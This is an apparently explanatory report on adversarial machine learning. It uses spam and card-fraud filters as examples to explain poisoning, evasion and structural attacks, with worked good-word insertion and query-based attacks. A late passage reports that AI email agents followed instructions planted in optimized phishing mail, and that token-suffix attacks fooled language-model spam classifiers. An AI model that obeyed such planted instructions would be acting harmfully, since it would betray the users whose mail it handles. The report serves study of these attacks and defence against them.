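# Poisoning, evasion and structural attacks: how adversarial machine learning classifies what an attacker can change

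## How a spam or fraud filter learns, and what can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that somebody is trying to defeat. A learning system fits a rule to past examples and applies it to new cases. Spam filters do this with mail, and banks' fraud detectors do it with card payments. In both settings, an attacker gains when the rule fails, and a defender builds or runs the system. Researchers often sort attacks by what the attacker can change. Poisoning corrupts the data from which the system learns. Evasion alters a case that the finished system has to judge. A structural attack changes the process that produces the cases, for example by altering the proportion of mail that is spam.

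The spam filters of around 2000 are a good place to see how this works, because they were simple enough to check by hand.

### One email through a filter that counts words

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that uses measured properties of a case, called features, to assign it to a class, here spam or legitimate. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) reduced each message to 500 features. Most recorded whether a given word was present. Others recorded details such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu or whether the message had an attachment. On 251 test messages, a filter that used only words caught 94.3% of the junk. With the other features added, it caught 98.3% and flagged no legitimate messages.

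The programmer Paul Graham made the idea popular with a cruder design. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, started with two piles of about 4,000 mails each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. The pile in which a mail lies is its label. In training, the stage at which the program fits its rule to data, it counts how often each word occurs in each pile. If a word occurs b times in n₁ spam mails and g times in n₀ legitimate ones, its spam score is roughly

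p = (b/n₁) / (b/n₁ + 2g/n₀)

Graham chose the 2 by trial and error to bias the filter towards treating mail as legitimate. Scores range from .01 to .99, and a word new to the filter gets .4.

Deployment is the stage at which the filter judges new mail. It picks the fifteen words whose scores lie furthest from a neutral .5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

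If P exceeds the threshold of .9, the filter treats the mail as spam. Multiplying the scores this way assumes that, within each class, the presence of one word does not affect the probability of another. This is untrue of language, which is why statisticians call the method "naive" Bayes, but it works better than the false assumption would suggest.

One spam that Graham worked through as an example contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a score of .99. It also contained "shortest" and "mandatory", at about .05, and "sorry", at .08, which were evidence that the mail was legitimate. The fifteen scores combined to .9027, just high enough for the filter to catch the mail.

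Graham proposed two delete buttons, an ordinary one and one marked "delete as spam". Each press adds the mail to the legitimate pile or the spam pile, which changes the counts, and the filter classifies the next mail using the new scores. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages.

### Two errors and the threshold between them

A false positive is a legitimate email that the filter flags as spam, and a false negative is spam that it lets through. False positives usually do more harm, because a missed spam wastes a second of the reader's time, while a lost job offer may matter for years. Graham put the difference for most users at an order of magnitude.

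How much worse a false positive is than a false negative depends on what happens to flagged mail. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tried three settings in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. They counted one false positive as equal to 999 false negatives if the system deletes flagged mail unseen. If it returns the mail and asks the sender to try again at a private address, they counted a false positive as 9 false negatives, or as 1 if the recipient does not care about the sender's trouble. On a collection of 2,893 messages, their best filter caught 83% of the spam with a weight of 1 and 63% with a weight of 999. They judged the filter unsafe to use at 999, because blocking a single legitimate message was enough to make it worse than having no filter.

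The general rule follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write x for the features of a mail and π for the class prior, or base rate: the share of mail that is spam before anyone looks at a feature. Write p(x | spam) for how often spam has exactly those features, and p(x | legitimate) for how often legitimate mail has them. Then

P(spam | x) = π p(x | spam) / [π p(x | spam) + (1 − π) p(x | legitimate)]

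Flagging the mail costs, on average, the price of a false positive times the probability that the mail is legitimate. Delivering it costs the price of a false negative times the probability that it is spam. The defender should flag when flagging is cheaper. Putting Bayes' rule into that comparison and rearranging gives:

flag x when p(x | spam) / p(x | legitimate) > (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative) × (1 − π)/π

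The left side, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the mail is of spam than of legitimate mail, and it depends only on the mail's contents. The right side is the threshold, which those contents don't affect. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives a slightly more general version, in which correct decisions may also carry a penalty or a reward.

Graham's formula omits π and divides each count by the number of emails in its own class, which amounts to assuming that half of all mail is spam. A score of .9 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, so using .9 as the threshold treats a false positive as nine times as bad as a false negative. The "madam" email, which scored .9027, had a likelihood ratio of about 9.3.

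Half is a convenient figure, but real mailboxes do not keep to it. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, took the daily counts that one user, Kristian Eide, had recorded over a month and found that the share of spam ranged from .32 to .9. With the cost ratio held at 9, the threshold moves a long way over that range:

| Share of spam (π) | (1 − π)/π | Threshold | The "madam" mail (ratio 9.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
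| .32 | 2.1 | 19 | deliver |
| .50 | 1 | 9 | flag |
| .90 | 0.11 | 1 | flag |

The same mail, with the same words, deserves a different decision on different days. Fawcett concluded that no fixed prior can be correct.

### Where the attacker gets in

Counting words in old mail is useful only if new mail resembles it. Statisticians state this as the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that the training mails and next month's mails are separate draws from one unchanging source. If that holds, the word frequencies and error rate measured on old mail are good estimates for new mail.

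Mail breaks the assumption even when nobody is attacking the filter. Fawcett describes a burst of spam in April 2003 that advertised playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted", whose vocabulary soon lost most of its value as evidence. Such fads arise independently of the filter, but attackers adapt their mail to it. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, start from the point that adversaries modify data because they gain by it, so the data in use stop matching the training data. Once a spammer finds a blind spot that let through one spam in a thousand last month, it may let through most of next month's spam.

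Evasion is the most direct way to exploit such a spot. Graham's filter once passed an advertisement that happened to contain "perl" and "python", which are common in a programmer's mail, and "morris", a friend's name. Its combined score works out to almost zero. Adding such words on purpose is evasion, and it leaves the filter unchanged. Rios Insua and colleagues measured the effect on a public data set by adding to spam a single word common in legitimate mail. The share of spam that got past a naive Bayes filter rose from 19% to 50%, though with wide variation between runs. The false positive rate did not change because the attacker had not altered any legitimate mail.

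An attacker can poison the filter by sending mail for the recipient to delete as spam, because the filter learns from those deletions. Suppose "invoice" occurs 40 times in 4,000 legitimate mails and 4 times in 4,000 spams, which gives it a score of .05. The attacker sends 400 junk mails that each contain the word once, and the recipient deletes them all as spam. After retraining, the score of "invoice" is .82, so real invoices look suspicious even though the recipient labelled every mail correctly.

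A spammer can carry out a structural attack by sending far more spam with the same wording. Each word keeps roughly its old score, because the formula divides by the size of the pile, but π, the share of spam, changes. If the added spam raises π from .5 to .9, the right threshold falls from 9 to 1. A filter that stays at 9 delivers a mail with a ratio of 5, even though the odds that such a mail is spam are now 45 to 1. A filter that lowers its threshold to 1 catches it, but also flags more of the legitimate mail. Rios Insua and colleagues use added spam that shifts the proportion as an example of a structural attack. Such an attack is hard for a defender to recognize, because the proportion in Eide's mailbox swung just as far in a month with no sign that anyone was trying to change the proportion itself.

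### How payment fraud differs

A fraud detector goes through the same cycle under harder conditions. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a five-layer system modelled on their industrial partner's. The terminal checks the PIN and the balance, then hand-written rules immediately block the most obvious frauds. After a payment goes through, a second set of hand-written rules and a trained classifier each give it a risk score. The classifier bases its score on how the payment compares with the cardholder's habits. Finally, human investigators phone the owners of the most suspicious cards.

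Fraud is rare, making up about 0.2% of the online purchases that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), covers all card payments, both in shops and online. It puts fraud at 0.033% of their value in 2024 and around 0.015% of their number. At π = .002 the factor (1 − π)/π is 499. Even if a missed fraud costs fifty times as much as a false alarm, a payment is worth flagging only if its combination of features is about ten times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. At this rate of fraud, even a detector that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine payments would raise more than five false alarms for every fraud it found.

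In practice, the threshold depends on how many cards investigators can check in a day, not on the formula. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore model the alerts as a fixed number of the riskiest payments each day. A burst of suspicious-looking payments would therefore push others off the list, even ones with high scores.

Labels also arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured the delay in a working system. The bank had blocked only 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Meanwhile, more than 90% of the accounts had at least one further payment within a day.

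The fraud labels that arrive quickly are a biased sample, because investigators check only cards that the system has already flagged. The system labels other payments as genuine if nobody disputes them for, say, a month, and then trains on them. A fraud that the cardholder never notices therefore enters the training data labelled as genuine, even though the thief did nothing to mislabel it. By contrast, a mail user who presses "delete as spam" has at least seen the message.

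These conditions also hamper the attacker. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) note that every experiment on the detector requires a stolen card, which costs money. The thief also learns little from an accepted payment, since an investigator may block the card the next day. They consider poisoning very difficult because a fraudster's payments would be a tiny share of the huge number the system processes. However, they add that a detector that retrains often may give recent payments more weight, which would make poisoning easier.

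### What an attacker can change, wants and knows

Poisoning, evasion and structural attacks differ in the attacker's capability, meaning what the attacker can change. Rios Insua and colleagues distinguish capability from the attacker's goal and knowledge, which also matter when a defender tries to foresee an attack.

An attacker with access to the training data can use that access for opposite goals. The "invoice" attack targets availability by making the filter block legitimate mail until its owner gives up on the filter. The attacker could instead target integrity by teaching the filter that a sales phrase is innocent, so that later spam gets through.

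Attackers also differ in what they know. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, lists four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the parameters that training produced. An attack is "white box" if the attacker knows all four, and "black box" if the attacker can only submit cases and watch the result. Most real attackers are somewhere in between. Graham's advice to train a separate filter on each user's mail was partly a way to limit what attackers knew. A spammer could still write any message, but could no longer tell which words a particular user's filter counted as evidence of legitimate mail.

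Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of a thief who splits one large purchase into several small ones. The thief's goal is money, the knowledge is that large payments attract attention, and the capability is control over the amount. Knowing about a feature is much less useful to an attacker who can't change it. For example, some detectors use the number of recent frauds at a shop's terminal. Lunghi and colleagues note that fraudsters generally cannot see that number. Even a thief who learned it would have no way to lower it before paying.

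## 2002 to 2005: spammers rewrite their messages

A spammer chooses every word of a spam, and so has more freedom than a card thief. Spammers began to use that freedom once word-counting filters became common. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, saw only two ways past such a filter: use more words typical of legitimate mail, or fewer typical of spam. These are usually called good-word insertion and bad-word obfuscation.

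Obfuscation disguises a word so that a person can still read it but the filter does not recognize it. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* gave the examples "V1agra" and "V i a g r a". Graham-Cumming (2003), who wrote the free filter POPFile, listed other tricks, such as sending the whole advertisement as a picture. Legitimate mail never contains these odd spellings, so once a filter has learned from a few examples, "V1agra" is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, gave this as the reason most of the simpler tricks failed. In August 2003, Graham's own filter was still catching over 99.7% of spam.

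### Guessing the good words

Good words avoid this weakness because they occur in legitimate mail, but the spammer has to find them. Graham had argued in 2002 that the most useful ones, such as the names of a recipient's friends, differ from person to person and that spammers have no way to learn them.

Graham-Cumming tested whether added words could get a spam past a filter, presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004, and described them again in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). When Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam, the filter delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages. Graham-Cumming then let the imaginary spammer learn which messages got through by putting a web bug in each one, a remote image that tells the sender when somebody opens the mail. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 messages with different random words to one user and trained a second filter on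 which ones arrived. This produced a small set of words that could get a spam through.

"Berkshire" and "Marriott" were apparently among them. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion of the experiment, Peters (2004) guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a Marriott for a conference in Berkshire. The words would have been useless against Peters's own filter.

Ten thousand messages is a lot to send to one person, who can stop the attack by turning off remote images. In the same discussion, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported a method that took less effort, which was to collect uncommon words found near his email address on public pages. His filter treated around 40% of them as strong evidence of legitimate mail. This method worked less well than sending 10,000 messages, but it undermines Graham's claim that spammers could not learn such words at all.

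Graham-Cumming, like many people at the time, called all of this "poisoning". In this report's terms it is evasion, because the attacker changes only the message, not the filter.

Wittel and Wu tried a method that needs no information about the recipient. They took one short spam message advertising anti-spyware software and added random words, either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words. They made 1,000 versions for each of seven numbers of added words and ran them through two free filters. SpamBayes, which can label a message "unsure", did so for 984 of the 1,000 messages with 50 common words. With 100 common words, it passed 943 as legitimate. Dictionary words were much less effective, and even 400 of them got only 858 messages through. The other filter, CRM114, let none through. SpamBayes may do better in practice than in this test. Graham-Cumming noted the criticism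 that the test messages had very little header information, which most such filters use heavily.

### A linear filter by hand

To see how many words an attacker needs, it helps to rewrite the filter as a sum. A naive Bayes filter multiplies one ratio per word, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each word then has a weight:

w = log [p(word | spam) / p(word | legitimate)]

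The weight is positive if the word is more typical of spam and negative if it is more typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Such a classifier is called linear.

Take a filter with the weights prize +2.0, free +1.5, click +1.0 and meeting −1.2, a constant of −0.5 and a threshold of 0. The mail "prize free click" scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 4.0, so it is spam. An attacker who knows the weights can change words in order of the size of their weights, removing those with positive weights and adding those with negative ones:

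| Change | Words in the mail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | prize, free, click | 4.0 |
| Remove "prize" | free, click | 2.0 |
| Remove "free" | click | 0.5 |
| Add "meeting" | click, meeting | −0.7 |

Three changes are enough, but any two would be too few because the two largest weights add up to only 3.5. If every change is equally hard to make, this greedy method always gives the lowest score for a given number of changes.

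Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, wrote the attack as an optimization problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i is in the original mail and 0 if it isn't, and let x′ᵢ describe the altered mail in the same way. The attacker solves

minimize Σ wᵢx′ᵢ subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n

where n is the largest number of words the attacker may change. They tested this on the TREC 2007 corpus, a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They trained on the first 10,000 emails in order of arrival and attacked the spam among the next 10,000. Their eight linear filters differed in the training method and in the number of words they used, from 1,000 to 20,000. Without an attack, the filters performed about equally well. Under attack, all the test spam got through after 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter. A logistic regression filter with 20,000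 words held out best, which the ordinary accuracy test gave no reason to expect.

These figures describe a worst case, since the attacker knew every weight. Biggio and colleagues also altered only the lists of words that represent the emails, not the emails themselves. Flipping a 1 to a 0 in a list is easy, but a spammer still has to write a message that matches it. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a later method that addresses this problem, the "magic word" attack. It first computes which feature changes would fool the filter, then finds words that produce those changes when added to a real email.

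### Dalvi's game

A defender who can work out the attack can prepare for it. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a three-step game.

First, the defender trains a naive Bayes filter on mail that nobody has tampered with.

Next, for each blocked spam, the spammer looks for the changes with the lowest total cost that would lower its score enough to pass. If that cost is more than delivery is worth, the spammer sends the spam unchanged.

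In the example above, suppose that removing "prize" loses the spammer 5 units of value, because the prize attracts the reader, and that every other change loses 1. Changing only the other three words lowers the score by 3.7 to 0.3, which the filter still classifies as spam. Any version that passes must therefore drop "prize" and change two other words, for a total loss of 7. If delivery is worth 6, the spammer doesn't disguise the message.

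Finally, the defender responds. When a mail x′ arrives, the filter considers every spam that the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

Here A(x) is the mail that the spammer sends in place of x. The filter puts this new probability into Bayes' rule. The probability of x′ among legitimate mail stays the same, because the spammer cannot change other people's mail. In the example, if the spammer turns "prize free click" into "click meeting", which looked innocent before, the filter adds the probability of the original spam to that of the disguised version. If the original is common enough, the filter flags the disguised version.

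Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter and one adapted to anticipate the attack on 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. They set the penalty for a false positive at ten times that for a false negative, and let the spammer add up to 20 words per email. The ordinary filter missed 94 spams before the attack and all 481 after it. The adapted filter missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. In a harder version, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. The ordinary filter then missed 408 spams and the adapted one missed 164.

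This success depends on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows the filter's weights but believes that the defender is not expecting an attack. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that players are unlikely to know each other's costs in practice, although they thought rough guesses were plausible. (Later Bayesian work gives the defender probabilities over those costs instead.)

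The formula also shows how the filter can fail if the assumptions are false. It assumes that the spammer disguises a spam whenever doing so is worthwhile, so it assigns zero probability to such a spam arriving in its original form. Taken literally, this means that the adapted filter would deliver the original spam if the spammer didn't bother to disguise it.

Dalvi and colleagues also continued the game for more rounds, with the filter learning from each round's mail. Once the spammer had used a set of good words, they became typical of spam, so the spammer stopped using them and they became good words again. The game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

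### Finding good words by asking the filter

A real spammer does not know the filter's weights, but can open an account at a large mail provider and see which test messages arrive. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek worked out how much a spammer could learn that way. They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (a form of logistic regression), on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They set both to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling errors.

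To find good words, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. The attacker changes the delivered message one word at a time to make it more like the blocked one, testing each version until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both are probably close to the filter's threshold. The attacker then takes the one that the filter blocked and tests each word in a dictionary by adding it to that version on its own. If the filter delivers the result, the added word is a good word.

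A slower version of the search finds the best good words. The attacker adds a spam-like word to the borderline message and tries each good word again. Only good words strong enough to outweigh the spam-like word get the message through. Repeating this with other spam-like words narrows the list.

Lowd and Meek compared these searches with an attack that used no test messages. For that attack, they chose words much more common in ordinary English text than in a public archive of spam. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

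| Source of the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek reckoned that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million spams delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. This supports Graham's advice to give every user a separate filter, because the spammer then gains much less from each search.

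The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two when nobody attacked it, missing 31% fewer spam messages. But an attacker could beat it much more easily by sending test messages, because it gave a few words very large weights.

A companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), examined how close a spammer could get to the fewest changes needed to disguise an ideal advertisement, using only test messages. The method starts with an email that passes the filter and makes it more like the advertisement. It undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one wherever the email still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing email with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change would do more than the two least effective changes in the current email combined, so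 the method would have made that swap instead of stopping. In their tests, over half the results were within 17% of the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it, but the median run against naive Bayes with a full dictionary used 261,000 test messages.

Frequent retraining was the only defense Lowd and Meek found effective. Words from the slower search had cut the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After they retrained the filters on mail that included disguised spam, the same attack cut it by at most 0.15%. How well this works in practice depends on whether defenders can retrain before spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" is possible. Retraining also gives the attacker a chance to poison the filter.

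### The message must still sell

Spammers want people to buy something, so getting past the filter isn't enough. Peters described a trick that would beat almost any personal filter. The spammer would reply to something the target had posted on a public mailing list and quote the whole post, and the target's own words would get the message through. But a reader who opens what looks like a reply and finds an advertisement is more likely to be angry than to buy anything.

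Researchers have modeled this limit in different ways. Dalvi and colleagues set a maximum that the spammer will give up to disguise a message. Lowd and Meek measured what the spammer gives up as the distance from the email that makes the best sales pitch, and noted that removing the product's name would probably hurt the pitch more than removing most other words. A card thief has a similar problem, since skipping a suspicious purchase means going without the goods.

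The limit restricts removing words more than adding them, because removing "prize" weakens the advertisement, while adding "meeting" at the bottom may do it little harm. The "invisible ink" trick on Graham-Cumming's 2003 list put random words where the reader would not see them. In the worked example, a spammer who keeps all three spam words could still pass by adding four good words with a weight of −1.2 each, which brings the score to −0.8. A defender might try to detect long lists of unrelated words, but Lowd and Meek pointed out in 2005 that a spammer could copy paragraphs from the internet that happen to be rich in good words. They also suggested that a language model could write sentences around the good words.

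### From words to pixels

The same idea applies to any classifier whose input an attacker can change. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually only slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) credits the discovery of adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues' 2014 work on image classifiers. The disguised spams of 2004 already fit the definition, but the image results were more surprising because the changes could be too small for a person to notice.

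For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here f is the classifier, L is its loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is), and ε is the most that any one value in the image may change. This is much like the spam problem, except that the limit is on the size of each change instead of the number of changed words.

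Tiny changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. Suppose that each has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker shifts every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Neural networks are not linear, so instead of fixed weights an attacker uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each value.

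The standard defense is adversarial training. The defender generates adversarial examples against the current model, trains the model to classify them correctly, and repeats. Formally, the defender chooses the model's parameters θ to

minimize the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all allowed changes δ

Lowd and Meek's retraining on disguised spam was a precursor to adversarial training, in which the defender searches for new attacks in every round instead of waiting for attackers to find them.

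### How newer text classifiers hold up

Text is harder to attack than images in one respect, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly darker but can't make a comparably small change to a word like "prize". The changed text also has to make sense. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) counts an altered sentence as adversarial only if it keeps its original meaning, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) adds that tests should check whether it still reads fluently. These requirements generalize the rule that a spam message must still sell its product.

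Deep learning alone did not solve the problem. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes DeepWordBug, an algorithm that automates bad-word obfuscation by choosing the words that most affect a classifier's decision and slightly changing their spelling. It reduced accuracy on a collection of Enron emails from 99% to 40%.

Howe and colleagues ran a more systematic test with language models trained to recognize spam. The models had between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, well short of the best systems of 2026. Both the smallest and the largest were at least 98% accurate on ordinary mail. The main attack added ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of each message. It started with arbitrary tokens, used the gradient to find promising replacements, kept the best one and repeated. This is a modern form of good-word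 insertion, although the added text need not contain real words.

Larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another that was less than a fiftieth of its size. Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training helped, but for every model size they tried, doubling both sides' computing power favored the attacker. This advantage shrank as models grew, and they thought it might eventually disappear.

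Other results suggest that simple edits have become somewhat less effective. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic tricks, such as swapping in synonyms or adding distracting sentences, barely affect Jev, a recent model for making decisions. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which adversarial training raised a phishing classifier's F1 score, which combines missed phishing and false alarms, from 86.2% to 91.7%. The same paper cites a drop in spam detection accuracy from 96% to 78% when ChatGPT had written the spam.

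That drop points to an attack that tests of small edits don't cover, in which an attacker uses a language model to write a completely new message that may be both persuasive and unlike anything in the training data. *AgentPhishing* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email against phishing messages that a program had improved. The program used feedback from the target agent, much as Graham-Cumming had used web bugs, and had to keep the messages realistic. Some agents that did well on existing phishing mail failed to recognize the new messages or followed the instructions in them.

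## 2006 to 2010: attacks sorted by whether they touch training

Retraining protected Lowd and Meek's filters against disguised spam, but it also lets an attacker's mail into the training data. Until 2006, researchers had mostly studied particular attacks, without a scheme that covered both evading a filter and corrupting its training data. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed one for intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for break-ins, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended the scheme and used spam as the example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) restated it. Rios Insua and colleagues later reused that title.

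### Three axes, one of them a capability

The Berkeley scheme describes an attack along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the trained system already makes. The second is the security violation, which is either integrity (letting harmful cases through) or availability (denying service to legitimate users, usually through false positives). The third is specificity, which runs from a targeted attack on one message to an indiscriminate attack on a wide class of messages.

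Positions on the three axes can be combined freely, so there are at least 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes of attack.

Barreno and colleagues treat only influence as a capability, because the other two axes describe the attacker's goals. An attacker with access to training data can use it to commit either violation, against one person or thousands. A spammer without that access can have the same goals but has to pursue them by other means.

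This is a coarse measure of capability, since it records whether the attacker can influence training but not how much. The group discussed the amount separately. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues asked what fraction of the training data the attacker controls and whether the attacker can also choose the labels. Huang and colleagues distinguished an attacker who can insert a few messages with any content from one who can alter all the data, but only slightly. A spammer is usually the first kind, while someone who adds traffic to a network is the second, because every measurement also includes other people's traffic.

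### Four attacks on one spam filter

The 2010 paper gives a spam example for each pair of influence and violation.

In the causative integrity attack, the spammer sends harmless mail so that the filter learns to accept a later advertisement. Before sending the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", the spammer sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that records only which words are present. Suppose "watch" occurs in 40 of 4,000 spams and 4 of 4,000 legitimate mails, which gives it a spam score of .83 under Graham's formula. If the filter then learns from 100 such harmless messages as legitimate mail, the score falls to .16.

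The difficulty is getting the filter to learn the attack messages as legitimate. A recipient who finds a message odd may delete it as spam, which would teach the filter the opposite. Huang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect users of a personal filter to label spam as legitimate, but noted that a webmail provider may have malicious users who mislabel mail.

The causative availability attack is a version of the "invoice" attack that uses many ordinary words instead of one. The Berkeley group tested it on SpamBayes, one of the two filters Wittel and Wu had tried to evade.

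The good-word insertion and obfuscation of 2002 to 2005 were exploratory integrity attacks. Huang and colleagues wrote that known attacks by real spammers tended to be of this type.

In one exploratory availability attack, the attacker sends a large spam campaign with the victim's address in the "From" line. The victim then receives undeliverable copies returned by mail servers, out-of-office replies, and angry demands to stop the spam. If the campaign is large enough, the victim can no longer find real mail among the replies.

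Each example has a targeted and an indiscriminate version. In the targeted version, a spammer has to get one fixed advertisement past the filter, while in the indiscriminate version, a spammer with many variants needs the filter to miss only one of them. In the flooding example, the target is a person's mailbox instead of a message, because a flood affects everything in the mailbox.

### The two games in order of moves

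Barreno and colleagues also modeled the attacks as games. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H, which turns a set of training mails X into a filter f. The training mails come from a distribution P_T, which gives the probability of each kind of mail, and the test mails E come from a distribution P_E. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E that produces P_E and, in the causative game, also a procedure A_T that produces P_T.

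| Step | Exploratory game | Causative game |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's move | Choose H | Choose H |
| Attacker's move | Choose A_E | Choose A_T and A_E |
| Source of training mail | A fixed P_T | P_T produced by A_T |
| Training | Draw X from P_T; f = H(X) | Draw X from P_T; f = H(X) |
| Source of test mail | P_E = A_E(X, f) | P_E = A_E(X, f) |
| Result | Draw E from P_E; add up the costs | Draw E from P_E; add up the costs |

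The total cost to the defender is

Σ C(x, f(x), y), over all mails (x, y) in E

where x is a mail, y is its true class and f(x) is the class that the filter assigns to it.

In both games, the attacker's procedure for test mail can use information about the trained filter, as Lowd and Meek's search for good words did. An attacker who already knows enough about the training data and algorithm may not need to probe the filter with messages. The defender has to choose H before seeing any of the attacker's mail, which is harder than in Dalvi's game, where the defender responded after the spammer had chosen a disguise.

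Influence determines the structure of the game by setting which moves the attacker has. Without the training move, A_T, the attacker can only look for weak spots in the existing filter, but an attacker who has it can help create them. Huang and colleagues later wrote both versions as a single game in which an exploratory attacker doesn't use the training move.

The violation and the specificity change only the cost function. Suppose a filter delivers three spams and blocks five legitimate mails, one of which is an order that a competitor wanted to suppress. If every error that serves the attacker's aim adds 1, the total is 3 under an integrity attack, 5 under an indiscriminate availability attack and 1 under an availability attack that targets the order. The players have the same moves available in each case, but they may choose different ones because the cost function differs.

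The games can also repeat, as they do when a filter retrains every week. The 2006 paper worked out a repeated causative attack on a very simple detector. The detector accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of its training data, then retrains on the points it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a point well outside that radius, and so places new points just inside the boundary on the desired side. Each round of retraining moves the average a little further. If the attacker supplies all the data, moving the average by D radii in T rounds takes M points, where

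M ≥ [(T − 1) / (T − D)]^(T − 1)

An attacker needs at least 27 points to move the detector three radii in four rounds, but the minimum falls to 10 over ten rounds. The attack is much harder if the detector starts with N genuine points and keeps them. Moving it D radii then takes at least N(e^D − 1) points, or about 19,000 for three radii when N is 1,000.

Whether an attack touches training also affects which defenses might work. Against causative attacks, Barreno and colleagues suggested regularization, which penalizes complicated rules so that the exact training data have less effect. Against exploratory attacks, they suggested hiding information about the filter. They also proposed adding some randomness to the filter's boundary to counter targeted attacks, because a small shift matters more to an attacker who needs one particular message to pass. They described these ideas as speculative.

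### A flood that need not fool the filter

These defenses do little for the victim whose mailbox is full of replies. Hiding the filter's weights doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to know them.

Suppose a mailbox receives 50 spam and 50 legitimate emails a day, and the filter misclassifies two of them, an error rate of 2%. The forged campaign adds 5,000 returned messages and replies, none of which is spam, and the filter correctly delivers them all. Its error rate falls to 0.04%, even though the victim wanted only about one in a hundred of the delivered emails.

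The example therefore fits its class rather loosely. Under the 2010 definition, exploratory attacks "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training", but the flood does not exploit misclassifications. If the filter retrains on delivered mail, the replies also enter its training data, so the flood affects training too. It still counts as an availability attack because, under the definition, denial of service "usually" comes from false positives, which leaves room for other causes.

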